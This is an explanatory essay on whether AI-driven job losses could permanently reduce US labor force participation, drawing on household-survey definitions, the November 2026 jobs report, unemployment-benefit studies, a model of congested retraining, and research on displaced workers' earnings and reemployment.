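# Could job losses from AI permanently shrink labor force participation?

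## What the participation rate measures and what a permanent fall would mean

The labor force participation rate is the share of adult civilians who have a job or are actively looking for one. In the United States it was 61.8 percent in November 2026. Economists use it alongside the unemployment rate, which leaves out everyone who has stopped looking for work. Someone who loses a job stays in the labor force while looking for another and leaves it if they stop looking.

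Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a growing share of the tasks that employers pay people to do, and some workers will lose their jobs as a result. The effect on the participation rate, which is the share of adults working or seeking work, depends on how many lose their jobs and what they do next. If they find other work after some months of unemployment, the rate will end up about where it began. But some may retire early, or live on disability benefits or a spouse's income, and never return to the labor force. If enough people did so and nobody replaced them, the rate would fall permanently.

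### Who is in the labor force

The American figures come from the Current Population Survey, usually called the household survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each month it samples about 60,000 households and asks what their members did in one week, usually the one containing the 12th. It covers everyone aged 16 or over living in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, except active-duty members of the armed forces and, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics specifies in its handbook of methods, people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. There is no upper age limit, so a retired woman of 90 who lives at home is counted in the denominator of the participation rate.

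The survey then puts each person in one of three groups. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) defines the groups by what people did, regardless of whether they receive unemployment benefits. Employed people did any paid work that week, worked in their own business or farm, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. People temporarily away from a job because of illness, vacation, bad weather or a strike also count as employed. Unemployed people had no work that week, were available for it, and had made a specific, active effort to find it in the previous four weeks, though people on layoff who expect to be recalled need not have searched. Everyone else is a nonparticipant.

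These definitions affect how job losses from AI would appear in the participation rate. An engineer who loses her job and drives for a delivery company three hours a week still counts as employed, so her job loss does not change the rate. An accountant who sent out his last application five weeks ago counts as a nonparticipant, even if he would start work tomorrow.

Write E for the number of employed people, U for the unemployed and N for nonparticipants. The three standard rates are:

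- participation rate = (E + U) / (E + U + N)
- unemployment rate = U / (E + U)
- employment-to-population ratio = E / (E + U + N)

In October 2026, 163.6 million people were employed, 7.1 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labor force. That gives a participation rate of 61.9 percent, an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent and an employment-to-population ratio of 59.3 percent. The unemployment rate calculation does not include people outside the labor force.

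The 105 million nonparticipants are mostly retirees, students, people caring for family and people too ill to work. Only 6.0 million of them said in October that they wanted a job. Of those, 1.6 million were available and had looked within the past year, and 448,000 were classed by the bureau as discouraged workers, who had quit looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. The number of discouraged workers leaves out some of the people a bad labor market has driven out. For example, a displaced worker of 60 who calls herself retired will not tell an interviewer that she wants a job, so she is not counted.

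A displaced person may now be in any of the three groups, because displacement refers only to how a past job ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor Force Characteristics (CPS)*, counts as displaced anyone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was not enough work, or because the employer abolished the position or shift. Someone fired for poor performance is not displaced. The bureau asks about displacement every two years in a supplement to the household survey. Prime-age people are those aged 25 to 54, an age range in which most people have finished school and few have retired.

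### How unemployment fell in November 2026 without more people working

The November 2026 jobs report shows why the unemployment rate alone cannot settle the question. Payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent as the labor force shrank by 178,000. The participation rate slipped from 61.9 to 61.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

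Part of the puzzle is that the payroll number comes from a different survey, which asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people are on their books. It omits most of the self-employed and counts a person with two jobs twice. But the household survey can produce the odd result by itself. Take the October figures, move 200,000 people from unemployed to nonparticipant, and leave everything else alone:

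| | October 2026 | October, with 200,000 unemployed people giving up the search | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed (millions) | 163.6 | 163.6 | 163.6 |
| Unemployed (millions) | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Labor force (millions) | 170.7 | 170.5 | 170.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 61.9% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

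The hypothetical middle column matches the real November. In that column, the unemployment rate fell even though nobody found a job. Gould read the report the same way in *A weakening labor market*, a commentary for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, writing that unemployment had ticked down for the "wrong" reasons and that the employment-to-population ratio had not moved.

The match does not prove that 200,000 people gave up looking for work, because these are net changes. If 200,000 unemployed people had found jobs while 200,000 employed people retired, every figure in the table would be the same. The changes are also small for a survey of this size. The bureau treats a monthly change in household-survey employment as statistically significant only at around 650,000, and the payroll survey's threshold, about 122,000, is also far above 6,000. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*,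 the economist Berger (2026) attributed the whole pattern to slow growth in the supply of workers and ordinary monthly noise, and pointed out that the prime-age employment-to-population ratio was unchanged at 80.7 percent. On a single month's evidence, his explanation is the stronger one. The November figures do show that falling unemployment is compatible with people leaving the labor force, so a low unemployment rate cannot show that displaced workers have found new jobs.

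Year-over-year changes in the labor force can also mislead, because each January the bureau adopts new population estimates from the Census Bureau without revising the earlier months, so the series jumps. Rainey also reported that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the past twelve months, a figure Berger attributes to this jump. An experimental version that smooths out the jump shows the labor force growing by 337,000 over the year, which is still a marked slowdown from growth of more than 1 million the year before.

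Comparisons within 2026 are cleaner because the new estimates were already in place in January. Participation fell by half a percentage point between January and August, to 61.6 percent, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It then recovered a little in the fall, for reasons economists still dispute.

### Why aging lowers the rate

The participation rate can also fall without any change in behavior at any age. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, 800 under 65 and 200 who are 65 or older. If 80 percent of the younger group and 20 percent of the older group participate, the labor force is 640 + 40 = 680 people, and the participation rate is 68 percent.

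Some years later the country still has 1,000 adults, but now 750 are under 65 and 250 are older. Each group's participation rate is the same as before. The labor force is 600 + 50 = 650 people, so the overall rate is 65 percent. It has dropped three points because 5 percent of adults moved from the younger group to the older one, where participation is 60 points lower (0.05 × 60 = 3).

If AI also pushes some of the younger group out of the labor force, and their participation falls from 80 to 78 percent, the labor force is 585 + 50 = 635 people and the rate is 63.5 percent. AI's effect is the 1.5-point difference between this rate and the 65 percent that aging alone would have produced, not the full 4.5-point fall from the original 68 percent. For the same reason, a national rate that never returns to its old level is weak evidence of lasting damage in an aging country.

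Economists often remove most of the effect of aging by looking only at prime-age people. But this also excludes everyone over 54, including the workers who can most easily retire early after a layoff. They can instead recompute the overall rate with the age mix held fixed, which keeps older workers in the data.

### Four meanings of "permanent"

A "permanent" fall in participation can mean at least four different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

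A permanent fall in participation can mean that some people who leave the labor force never work again. For example, a 58-year-old bookkeeper might lose her job, search for a year, stop looking, and stay out of the labor force until she dies. Many people who leave later return, so researchers have to follow the same people for years to find out how common permanent exits are. Of the 7.1 million Americans unemployed in October 2026, 2.3 million were reentrants, meaning people who had worked before, left the labor force, and come back to look for a job.

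A permanent fall in participation can mean that a generation is less likely to work or look for work throughout its life. People who leave school when entry-level jobs are scarce might have lower participation at 30, 40 and 50 than people born ten years earlier had at those ages. This could happen even if no one in the younger generation had lost a job.

A permanent fall in participation can mean that a town stays depressed. Employment may still be low twenty years after a town loses its main employer, even though many of the people who lost those jobs have moved away or died and many of the residents now out of work never worked for that employer.

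A permanent fall can also mean that the national participation rate settles lower after the shock ends than aging alone would have left it. This is the full claim, and economists call it hysteresis when a temporary shock causes the lasting fall.

The national participation rate can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never return to the labor force. In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults aged 20 to 69, with 20 people at each age, 16 of every 20 participate, so the rate is 80 percent. Each year the people who turn 70 drop out of the count and 20 new people aged 20 come in. One year, AI displaces 50 workers in their fifties, five at each age from 50 to 59, and all of them leave the labor force for good. The rate falls at once to 75 percent and stays there for ten years. Then the oldest of the 50 reach 70, and the rate starts to climb by half a point a year. Twenty years after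 the layoffs it is back at 80 percent, because the young people coming in participated as often as young people always had. Economists call this kind of slow recovery from a temporary shock persistence.

The participation rate can also fall permanently without AI causing anyone to leave the labor force. Suppose that in this country, from some year onward, only 15 of each new group of 20 people ever enter the labor force. The rate falls a little each year, and after fifty years, when the whole population comes from these groups, it is 75 percent.

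AI may displace workers year after year, a possibility the word "shock" tends to hide. If five people in every group lost their jobs on reaching 55 and left the labor force for good, the participation rate would settle at 72.5 percent and stay there for as long as the displacement continued, even though each person's exit would last at most fifteen years. A continuing cause can therefore hold the rate down without any hysteresis.

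### The argument as a chain of premises

The argument that job losses from AI will permanently shrink participation runs like this:

1. AI displaces many workers. (Refuted if workers in jobs that AI can do lose them no more often than comparable workers elsewhere.)
2. A sizeable share of those workers exit the labor force. (Refuted if they leave it hardly more often than similar people who kept their jobs.)
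3. They stay out. (Refuted if surveys that follow the same people find most of them working or looking again within a few years.)
4. New entrants do not make up the loss. (Refuted if young people reach the participation rates that older generations had at the same ages.)

The conclusion is that the national participation rate settles lower than aging alone would have made it. The argument fails if any one premise is false, but participation could still fall, because fewer young people might enter the labor force even if every displaced worker found a new job.

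The permanent fall in participation depends on how many workers lose their jobs and what share of them leave the labor force for good. One percentage point of the American adult population is about 2.8 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Worker Displacement*, counted 3.3 million workers displaced from all causes between January 2023 and December 2025, out of jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 15.7 percent of them were out of the labor force, according to Distribution Strategy's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. At that share, about 17.6 million such workers, roughly a tenth of the labor force, would have to be displaced to lower participation by one point, assuming that none of those who left returned and none would have retired anyway. If half returned, it would take about 35 million.

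The 15.7 percent is the weak spot in this calculation because it comes from a period when unemployment was low and most displaced workers who wanted another job could find one. If AI displaced many millions of people with similar skills within a few years, they would compete with one another for the remaining work, and the share who gave up might be much higher.

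## How a displaced worker comes to stop looking

In a large wave of layoffs, the share of displaced workers who stop looking for work could rise sharply or hardly at all, depending on why they stop. Economists usually treat leaving the labor force as a choice, in which a person keeps looking for work as long as the expected value of finding it exceeds the value of stopping.

Suppose an employer replaces a 62-year-old claims analyst with an AI system. The lowest pay she would work for, which economists call her reservation wage, is $3,000 a month. The jobs she could get pay $4,000, so having one is worth $1,000 a month more to her than staying home, or $60,000 over the five years until she plans to retire. Looking for work costs her the equivalent of $1,500 a month in time, travel and frustration. Another month of searching is worthwhile if it gives her at least a 2.5 percent chance of a job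 (1,500 / 60,000).

Now suppose that thousands of other analysts also lose their jobs, and the pay on offer falls to $3,250. A job is now worth only $15,000 to her, so she needs a 10 percent chance of finding one each month to keep searching, and the extra competition has probably reduced her chances. A 37-year-old with the same preferences and 30 years left to work would need only a 1.7 percent chance, even at the lower pay. The same layoffs can therefore drive older workers out of the labor force while younger ones keep searching.

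Pensions, disability benefits and a spouse's earnings make it easier to live without a job, so they raise the reservation wage, the lowest pay a worker will accept. Mas and Pallais offered job applicants randomly varied wages and hours, and estimated that the applicants valued their time out of work at 58 percent of full-time earnings, according to Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026). By that estimate, pay would have to fall by more than two-fifths before the average applicant preferred to stay at home. But job applicants are probably keener to work than the average displaced worker, and a 62-year-old with a pension might stop working after a much smaller pay cut.

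### Discouraged workers and added workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of discouraged workers includes people who stop looking because they believe there are no jobs for them or that they lack the schooling for one. It would probably exclude the claims analyst if she stopped looking because the pay was too low.

Between September 2025 and September 2026 the number of discouraged workers fell from 537,000 to 394,000, while the number of people outside the labor force rose from 103.0 million to 105.3 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People not in the labor force and multiple jobholders by sex*. Part of that rise may come from the new population estimates that the bureau adopted in January. The fall in discouraged workers is evidence against a wave of people despairing of finding work, though we can learn little from it about early retirement.

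Job loss can also bring people into the labor force. If a warehouse manager loses his job and his wife, who had been at home, starts looking for work, the couple has two people in the labor force instead of one. If he later stops looking and she finds a job, the couple is back to one. Economists call her entry the added-worker effect. It makes the national loss of participation smaller than the number of displaced workers who leave the labor force, but it occurs only when the spouse was not already working or looking. When both partners already have jobs and one is displaced, the other's income may make it easier for the displaced partner to stop searching.

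### What longer unemployment benefits did

Unemployment insurance provides a test of whether people weigh searching against stopping, because states pay it only to people who are available for work and actively looking. Extending benefits raises the value of searching but not of stopping, so it should keep people in the labor force. It also makes unemployment easier to bear, so recipients might put off taking a job.

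During the recession of 2007–09, the maximum length of unemployment benefits in the United States rose from the usual 26 weeks to 99. The rules for extensions were complicated enough that states with similar economies had different limits. In April 2011, for example, Texas and Arkansas both had unemployment rates of 8.0 percent, but a worker could draw benefits for up to 93 weeks in Texas and 71 in Arkansas.

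Valletta (2014), in *Recent extensions of U.S. unemployment benefits*, used these differences to estimate how longer benefits affected job losers, tracking them month to month in the household survey. Among those who had been out of work for at least 26 weeks in 2007–11, 7.8 percent found a job in a typical month and 9.3 percent left the labor force. Ten extra weeks of benefits lowered the monthly rate of leaving the labor force by about half a percentage point. (The journal first printed this figure without its minus sign and corrected it in 2015.) The job-finding rate fell by 0.3 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2000–04, when a milder recession had also led to extensions, ten extra weeks lowered the exit rate by 1.75 points and the job-finding rate by 0.1.

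Valletta also ran the analysis on unemployed people who usually could not claim benefits because they had quit their jobs or had just entered the labor force. Longer benefits had no clear effect on how fast these people left unemployment. This makes it less likely that long benefits were simply a marker of a bad local economy.

Farber, Rothstein and Valletta (2015), in *The Effect of Extended Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, extended the analysis to the years when the extra benefits ended, using about 37,000 spells of unemployment that had lasted at least three months. Having benefits available lowered the monthly chance of leaving the labor force by 3.1 percentage points in 2008–11 and by 2.1 points in 2012–14, from an average of about 10 percent. The estimated effects on the chance of finding a job were 0.1 and 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

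Their second method, by contrast, showed no detectable effect on either job finding or exit. It compared people in the affected range of unemployment durations before and after the extra benefits ended. One possible reason for the result is that it is hard to date when a program ended for any one person. Valletta left the years after 2011 out of his study because people already drawing a tranche of benefits could usually finish it, sometimes for months after the official cutoff. Misdating the end of benefits pushes the estimates toward zero. Even so, the evidence that benefits keep people searching is weaker for 2012–14 than for the years before.

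The main difference in these results was whether people without a job kept looking for one. A worker who runs out of benefits is more likely to stop looking, and no more likely to be employed. This counts against the view that benefits only discourage work. If that were their only effect, people with longer benefits would have found jobs more slowly, and those who lost their benefits would have gone back to work.

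But longer benefits did not lead many more people back to work either. At Valletta's monthly rates, about 46 percent of the long-term unemployed would find a job before they gave up. If ten more weeks of benefits lowered the exit rate by half a percentage point and did not change the job-finding rate, the figure would be 47 percent. Some recipients may also have searched just enough to qualify. *Extended Unemployment Insurance and Job Search* (2014), a study of time-use diaries, found that the extensions reduced the probability that women searched for work by more than 10 percentage points. One active effort to find work in four weeks is enough to count as unemployed, so a person can search much less and remain in the labor force.

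The end of the extra benefits had a small effect on the national participation rate. Farber and colleagues estimated that it pushed about 8,000 people a month out of the labor force in 2013 and about 30,000 a month in the first half of 2014, for a total of 321,000 people by June 2014, or 0.13 points of participation. About 12 percent of long-term unemployed job losers left the labor force each month, so many of these people would soon have left anyway. Allowing for this reduces the effect to 0.07 points. Farber and colleagues put the upper limit at about 0.1 points.

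Another study of the same event points the other way. *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment* compared areas on either side of state borders after Congress let the extensions lapse in December 2013, and concluded that the cut raised employment by 2.1 million in 2014. More than 1.1 million of those workers, about 0.4 points of participation, would otherwise have been outside the labor force. Comparisons of whole areas can pick up jobs that employers create when benefits end, which comparisons of individual workers miss, but they are harder to get right. In *Interpreting Recent Quasi-Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2016) describe two difficulties. Benefits get longer because the labor market is bad, and people may react to the policy they expect as well as the one in force. The total effect of benefits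 on participation is therefore still in dispute. The studies of individuals are a better guide to when a jobless person stops looking, and they suggest that some people close to giving up will keep searching if it is worth a little more to them.

### A model of many workers retraining at once

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, uses this evidence to study what would happen if AI displaced workers much faster than they could move to other jobs. His model keeps the total amount of automation fixed and varies only how fast it happens.

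It starts with an S-shaped adoption curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as few uses remain. If *a* is the share of eventual automation that has already happened, then:

- growth in *a* per year = speed × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of labor tasks, counted as whole workers, and that a tenth of this has already happened. That leaves 31.5 percent of the workforce still to be displaced, regardless of the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level at a speed of 0.30, and 4.4 years at a speed of 1.

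Displacement is fastest when adoption is half complete. On the slow path, it peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, or about 4.5 million people at the current size of the American labor force. On the fast path, it peaks at 8.75 percent, or about 15 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counted 7.4 million displaced workers in 2023–25, or about 2.5 million a year, including those who had held their jobs for less than three years.

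Displaced workers then join a queue to retrain and find new work. The queue moves at a limited speed because instructors, training places and job counselors are scarce. If *U* is the number of workers in the queue and *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year, then:

- workers who complete the move each year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U* / *Z*))

When the queue is short, each worker completes the move at a rate of 1.26 a year, an average wait of about nine and a half months. This rate comes from records of federally funded training for dislocated workers. In the main scenario, *Z* is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slow path. If the queue grows to 10 percent of the workforce, the system runs almost at its limit and the average wait is about four years.

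Moving into new work also pays less when many people do it at once. In the model, if displaced workers equal to 10 percent of the workforce had moved into the jobs that AI does not do, the wage in those jobs would be about 9 percent lower than at the start. The model includes no productivity gains from AI in those jobs to offset the fall.

While they wait, workers get occasional chances to leave the labor force, on average about once every three and a half years. A chance might be a disability claim for a 45-year-old or early retirement for a 63-year-old. Its value, which includes free time as well as money, varies from person to person. A worker takes it if it is worth more than staying in the queue, and in the model nobody who leaves comes back. The claims analyst faces the same choice, except that the odds and the pay now depend on how many other people are in the same position.

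Levy Yeyati sets the numbers in this exit rule so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave for good on the slow path, matching his estimate from a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. The rule must also reproduce Valletta's finding on how much extending benefits reduces exits, assuming that a quarter of those exits are permanent.

When he speeds up adoption but keeps the rule fixed, the share of displaced workers who leave rises from 8.0 to 26.0 percent, even though AI displaces the same number of people in the end. If the system can handle only half as many workers a year, the share rises from 24.4 to 45.3 percent. Each additional displaced worker also delays everyone else in the queue. He estimates that, at the peak of the slow path, this delay costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the worker's own transition costs.

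### How much weight the model can bear

The 8.0 percent on the slow path is an input, so only the increase to 26.0 percent is a prediction. The input comes from a single snapshot of 1,425 people who had lost jobs in the previous three years. Levy Yeyati counts people as having exited if they were out of the labor force and had either received unemployment benefits or worked since losing the job. He excludes people who were still unemployed from the calculation.

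Levy Yeyati's 8 percent could be too low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 13.1 percent of all displaced workers were outside the labor force in January 2026. Leaving out the unemployed, as he does, would raise that to about 16 percent, twice his figure. But the snapshot, which he calls a proxy, could also overstate lasting exits, because some of these people will look for work again and some would have retired even if they had kept their jobs. His robustness tables change many other assumptions but always fit the model to the same 8 percent, so they do not show how much the 26 depends on it.

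The assumption that a quarter of withdrawals persist has little effect on the productivity gain needed to make up for the output lost by speeding up adoption. Levy Yeyati tried 15 and 35 percent, and the required gain stayed close to 12 percent because he refits the exit rule to the 8 percent each time, which offsets most of the change.

A more serious problem is how far the model extrapolates from the benefits evidence. In his calculation, ten extra weeks of benefits were worth about one month of average earnings to a worker. Under the exit rule he derives from this, a worker takes about 5 percent of the chances to leave if staying in the queue is worth 10.6 years of average earnings, and about 95 percent if it is worth 9.3 years. Those two values differ by 16 months of earnings, but the evidence covers a change of one month. People may well respond to a large loss in the same way as to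 a small one, but nobody has observed this.

Nobody has measured the system's capacity either, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. The federal program that supplied his retraining times trained only 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year, about 0.02 percent of the labor force. But most displaced workers find new jobs without it. Of the 7.4 million people displaced in 2023–25, 67.6 percent had jobs again by January 2026. That is about 1.7 million people for each year of layoffs, or 1 percent of the labor force a year. There was no obvious queue at the time, so the true limit is higher, and could be well above the 2.6 percent he assumes. It could also be lower for people whose old skills have lost their value. When he lets capacity grow by 5 percent a year, the damage from faster adoption shrinks only modestly.

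The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The direction requires only that moving to new work takes longer when more people try to do it at once, and that some people give up when the move takes longer.

### From exit shares to points of participation

The drop in the national participation rate, in percentage points, equals the share of the labor force displaced, times the share of those workers who leave the labor force, times the participation rate, which Xinhua reported as 61.8 percent for November 2026. If AI displaced 6.5 percent of workers, close to a Goldman Sachs estimate, and 8 percent of them left the labor force, the rate would fall by 0.065 × 0.08 × 61.8 = 0.3 points. The table applies the same calculation to Levy Yeyati's other figures.

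| Share of workers displaced | 8 percent of them exit | 26 percent of them exit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 percent (about 11 million people) | 0.3 points (0.9 million) | 1.0 point (2.9 million) |
| 31.5 percent (about 54 million people) | 1.6 points (4.3 million) | 5.1 points (14 million) |

The 1.0 in the top right is probably too high. It applies the model's 26 percent exit rate, which results from a long queue, to a fifth as many displaced workers, who would form a much shorter one. For the same congestion to occur, the system would have to handle only about 0.5 percent of the workforce, or 900,000 people, a year. Displaced American workers have recently been returning to work at almost twice that rate.

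All four figures are on the high side for a given exit share because they leave out the added-worker effect and include leavers who would have left anyway. They also don't account for people who come back. A fall of 5.1 points would be ten times the drop between January and August 2026, but it would require AI to displace almost a third of the workforce within several years.

Even a loss of that size would fade as the leavers reached retirement age, if the displacement stopped. It would fade faster if they were older when they left. In Levy Yeyati's survey data, people aged 55 to 67 were only about a fifth of displaced workers but almost half of the exits. People aged 35 to 54 made up another third of the exits.

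If all the exits in the 1.6-point case happened at once, with that mix of ages, and everyone retired at 67, the loss would be about 0.8 points after 12 years and 0.3 points after 32 years. It would disappear after 47 years, when the youngest leavers reached 67. On the slow path, the loss would never reach 1.6 points, because many of the older workers who left in the first years would pass 67 before the last workers lost their jobs. The fast path could leave a longer-lasting loss, because older workers already leave at high rates in ordinary times, so a long queue may add mostly younger people to those who leave, and they have decades to go before retirement. The model cannot be used to check this, because it applies the same exit rule at every age.

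If displacement continued, new leavers would replace those who reached retirement age. With the same mix of ages, the average leaver would spend about 18 years out of the labor force before turning 67. If AI displaced an extra 1 percent of the workforce every year and 8 percent of those workers left for good, labor force participation would fall by about 0.9 percentage points over several decades and then level off. If 26 percent left for good, it would fall by about 2.9 points.

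## Earnings and reemployment after a job loss

Most displaced workers find another job, but it often pays much less than the one they lost. Economists have measured these losses for decades and call them scarring when they last. Larger losses can reduce participation because low pay makes searching for work less worthwhile, as it did for the 62-year-old claims analyst. But someone who takes a job at three-quarters of their old pay is still in the labor force, so economists can find large earnings losses even among people who stayed in it.

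### Comparing people who lost jobs with people who kept them

Suppose a machinist earned $6,000 a quarter before his plant cut its workforce and earns $5,000 a quarter six years later. Over the same years, a similar machinist who kept his job went from $6,500 to $7,000 a quarter. If the laid-off machinist's pay had also risen by $500, he would now earn $6,500. The job loss therefore costs him $1,500 a quarter, or 25 percent of his old pay, although his pay fell by $1,000.

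*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) made this comparison in Pennsylvania and found a loss of the same size. The economists used a 5 percent sample of the earnings records that employers filed each quarter for the state's unemployment insurance system from 1974 to 1986. From it they selected 9,568 workers who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. All had worked for the same employer since at least 1974. The median age of those who left was 37.

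The records do not give the reason a worker left. To avoid mixing layoffs with quits and firings, the economists looked separately at employers whose workforce had shrunk to more than 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. Most people who leave a firm in that condition do so because the firm is shrinking. The basic equation is:

- a worker's earnings in a quarter = the worker's usual level + the general level of earnings that quarter + an effect of age and sex + the effect of being *k* quarters before or after the job loss + chance variation

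The economists assumed that job loss had no effect on workers who stayed, and used those workers' earnings to work out what everyone's pay would have been without the layoffs. They estimated the effect of job loss for each quarter from five years before it to more than six years after. They also ran a version that let each worker's pay grow at its own rate, in case employers tended to lay off people whose pay was already growing slowly. That version gave an even larger loss.

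The earnings of workers who left shrinking firms began to fall below expected levels three years before they lost their jobs, partly because their employers were already laying them off temporarily. In their last quarter before leaving, they earned about $1,000 less than expected. Six years afterward they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Because earnings fell so early, an estimate that used only the year before the layoff for comparison would have put the loss at about half its true size. People who left healthier firms, many of whom had probably quit, caught up within three to five years.

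The 25 percent estimate compares laid-off workers only with people who kept the same job until the end of 1986, which no worker in 1982 could count on doing. Some of the machinist's colleagues would have lost their jobs a few years later anyway, so the estimate measures his loss against an unusually secure career. When the economists compared laid-off workers with people who stayed at the same shrinking firms, the estimated loss after five years fell from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200.

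### Losses in recessions and expansions

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to follow men nationwide from 1974 to 2008. It studied men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees and left while it was shrinking by 30 percent or more. Men in the comparison group had to keep their jobs only in the year of the layoff and the next two years, a looser requirement than in the Pennsylvania study.

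| | Lost the job in an expansion | Lost the job in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings loss in the first year | 25 percent | 39 percent |
| Earnings loss 10 to 20 years later | about 10 percent | 15 to 20 percent |

Davis and von Wachter added up the earnings losses over 20 years, discounting them at 5 percent a year so that later losses count for less. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if they lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

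The state of the job market when a person is laid off matters for years afterward. Workers laid off when unemployment is 5 percent have lost 18 percent of their old earnings two years later, compared with 26 percent when unemployment is 9 percent. But the unemployment rate explains only about a fifth of how much this loss varies from year to year, so economists could not use it to predict precisely how much workers would lose in a wave of AI layoffs.

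The early 1980s give some idea of what a large wave of job losses looks like. In 1983, 5.0 percent of the men in this group lost their jobs in mass layoffs, up from 1.9 percent in 1980. That rate is between the peak yearly rates in Levy Yeyati's slow and fast paths of AI adoption, which are 2.6 and 8.75 percent, although his figures cover the whole workforce. Of the men who had been with a larger firm for at least three years in 1979, 16 percent lost a job in a mass layoff by 1985.

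These studies concentrate on the costliest layoffs. Only about a third of male workers aged 50 or under in the industries Davis and von Wachter could follow met their conditions on tenure and firm size. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter around 2011, and Davis and von Wachter thought many of these layoffs, perhaps most, did little financial harm. If AI mostly displaced people who had been in their jobs for a year or two, the average loss would be smaller than the table suggests.

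### Why the new job pays less

The loss of skills that are useful only in a worker's old industry doesn't fully explain the drop in earnings, because Pennsylvania manufacturing workers who found jobs at another firm in the same narrow industry also lost a great deal. Six years after losing their jobs, they earned 20 percent less than expected. Those who moved to a different manufacturing industry fared about the same, earning 18 percent less, but those who left manufacturing altogether earned 38 percent less.

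Jacobson and colleagues concluded that much of the loss came from something tied to the old job, but they could not tell whether it was a high-paying employer, knowledge of how the firm worked, seniority, or a good fit between the worker and the job. If knowledge of the firm were the main cause, workers' pay should have caught up as they learned their new jobs, but it grew no faster than it would have if they had stayed.

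A bad local economy explains only part of the long-term earnings loss. Workers laid off around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in 1982–83, lost about $700 a quarter more in the long run than workers laid off around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 percent. Even if the economy throughout Pennsylvania had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

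Another explanation is that people have to start again at the bottom. In some economic models, an unemployed person takes one of the worse-paid jobs available and then moves up by changing employers. Davis and von Wachter adjusted a model of this kind to match how often Americans move in and out of unemployment, and it produced less than a quarter of the earnings losses they had measured. They concluded that the standard models greatly understate how serious it is to lose a job.

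The causes matter for participation because they affect the offers a displaced worker gets. A claims analyst who loses a job with a generous employer can still get the usual wage for claims analysts elsewhere. But if AI can do claims analysts' work, every employer will pay less for her skills, and some will not need them at all. She is then more likely to find that no job pays enough to be worth taking.

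### Who was working again in January 2026

The best current count of reemployment comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January 2026 displaced worker survey. Among long-tenured workers, meaning those who had held the lost job for at least three years, 66.1 percent were working, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were out of the labor force. The share working fell with age, from 72.9 percent among prime-age workers to 38.6 percent among those 65 and over.

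The full breakdown by age is available for earlier surveys. The table compares figures for January 2026 with those for January 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, and January 2004, from *Table 1. Displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

| Age | Working, 2026 | Working, 2024 | Out of the labor force, 2024 | Out of the labor force, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
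| 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 74.5% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 55.3% | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 63.3% |
| All aged 20 and over | 66.1% | 65.7% | 18.2% | 15.0% |

In 2024 about 470,000 long-tenured displaced workers were out of the labor force. More than 70 percent of them were 55 or older, and 134,000 were prime-age. The overall share out of the labor force was higher than in 2004, but the share for prime-age workers was lower. Much of the overall increase came from a change in age mix, as people 55 or older went from about a fifth of long-tenured displaced workers in 2004 to more than a third in 2024. With the 2004 age mix, the 2024 share out of the labor force would have been about 13.5 percent instead of 18.2 percent.

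Some of these figures are unreliable. The share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who were out of the labor force fell from 36.6 percent in 2024 to 19.6 percent in 2026. Judging by the size of the whole sample, the 2024 figure was probably based on only about a hundred respondents, so part of the fall is likely due to chance.

The time between job loss and interview also varies widely in the survey. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the 2026 interview, while someone laid off in December 2025 had about a month. Many of the 18.3 percent who were unemployed will therefore have found work since. Others will have given up looking, so 15.7 percent is not the final share who left the labor force, even for this group.

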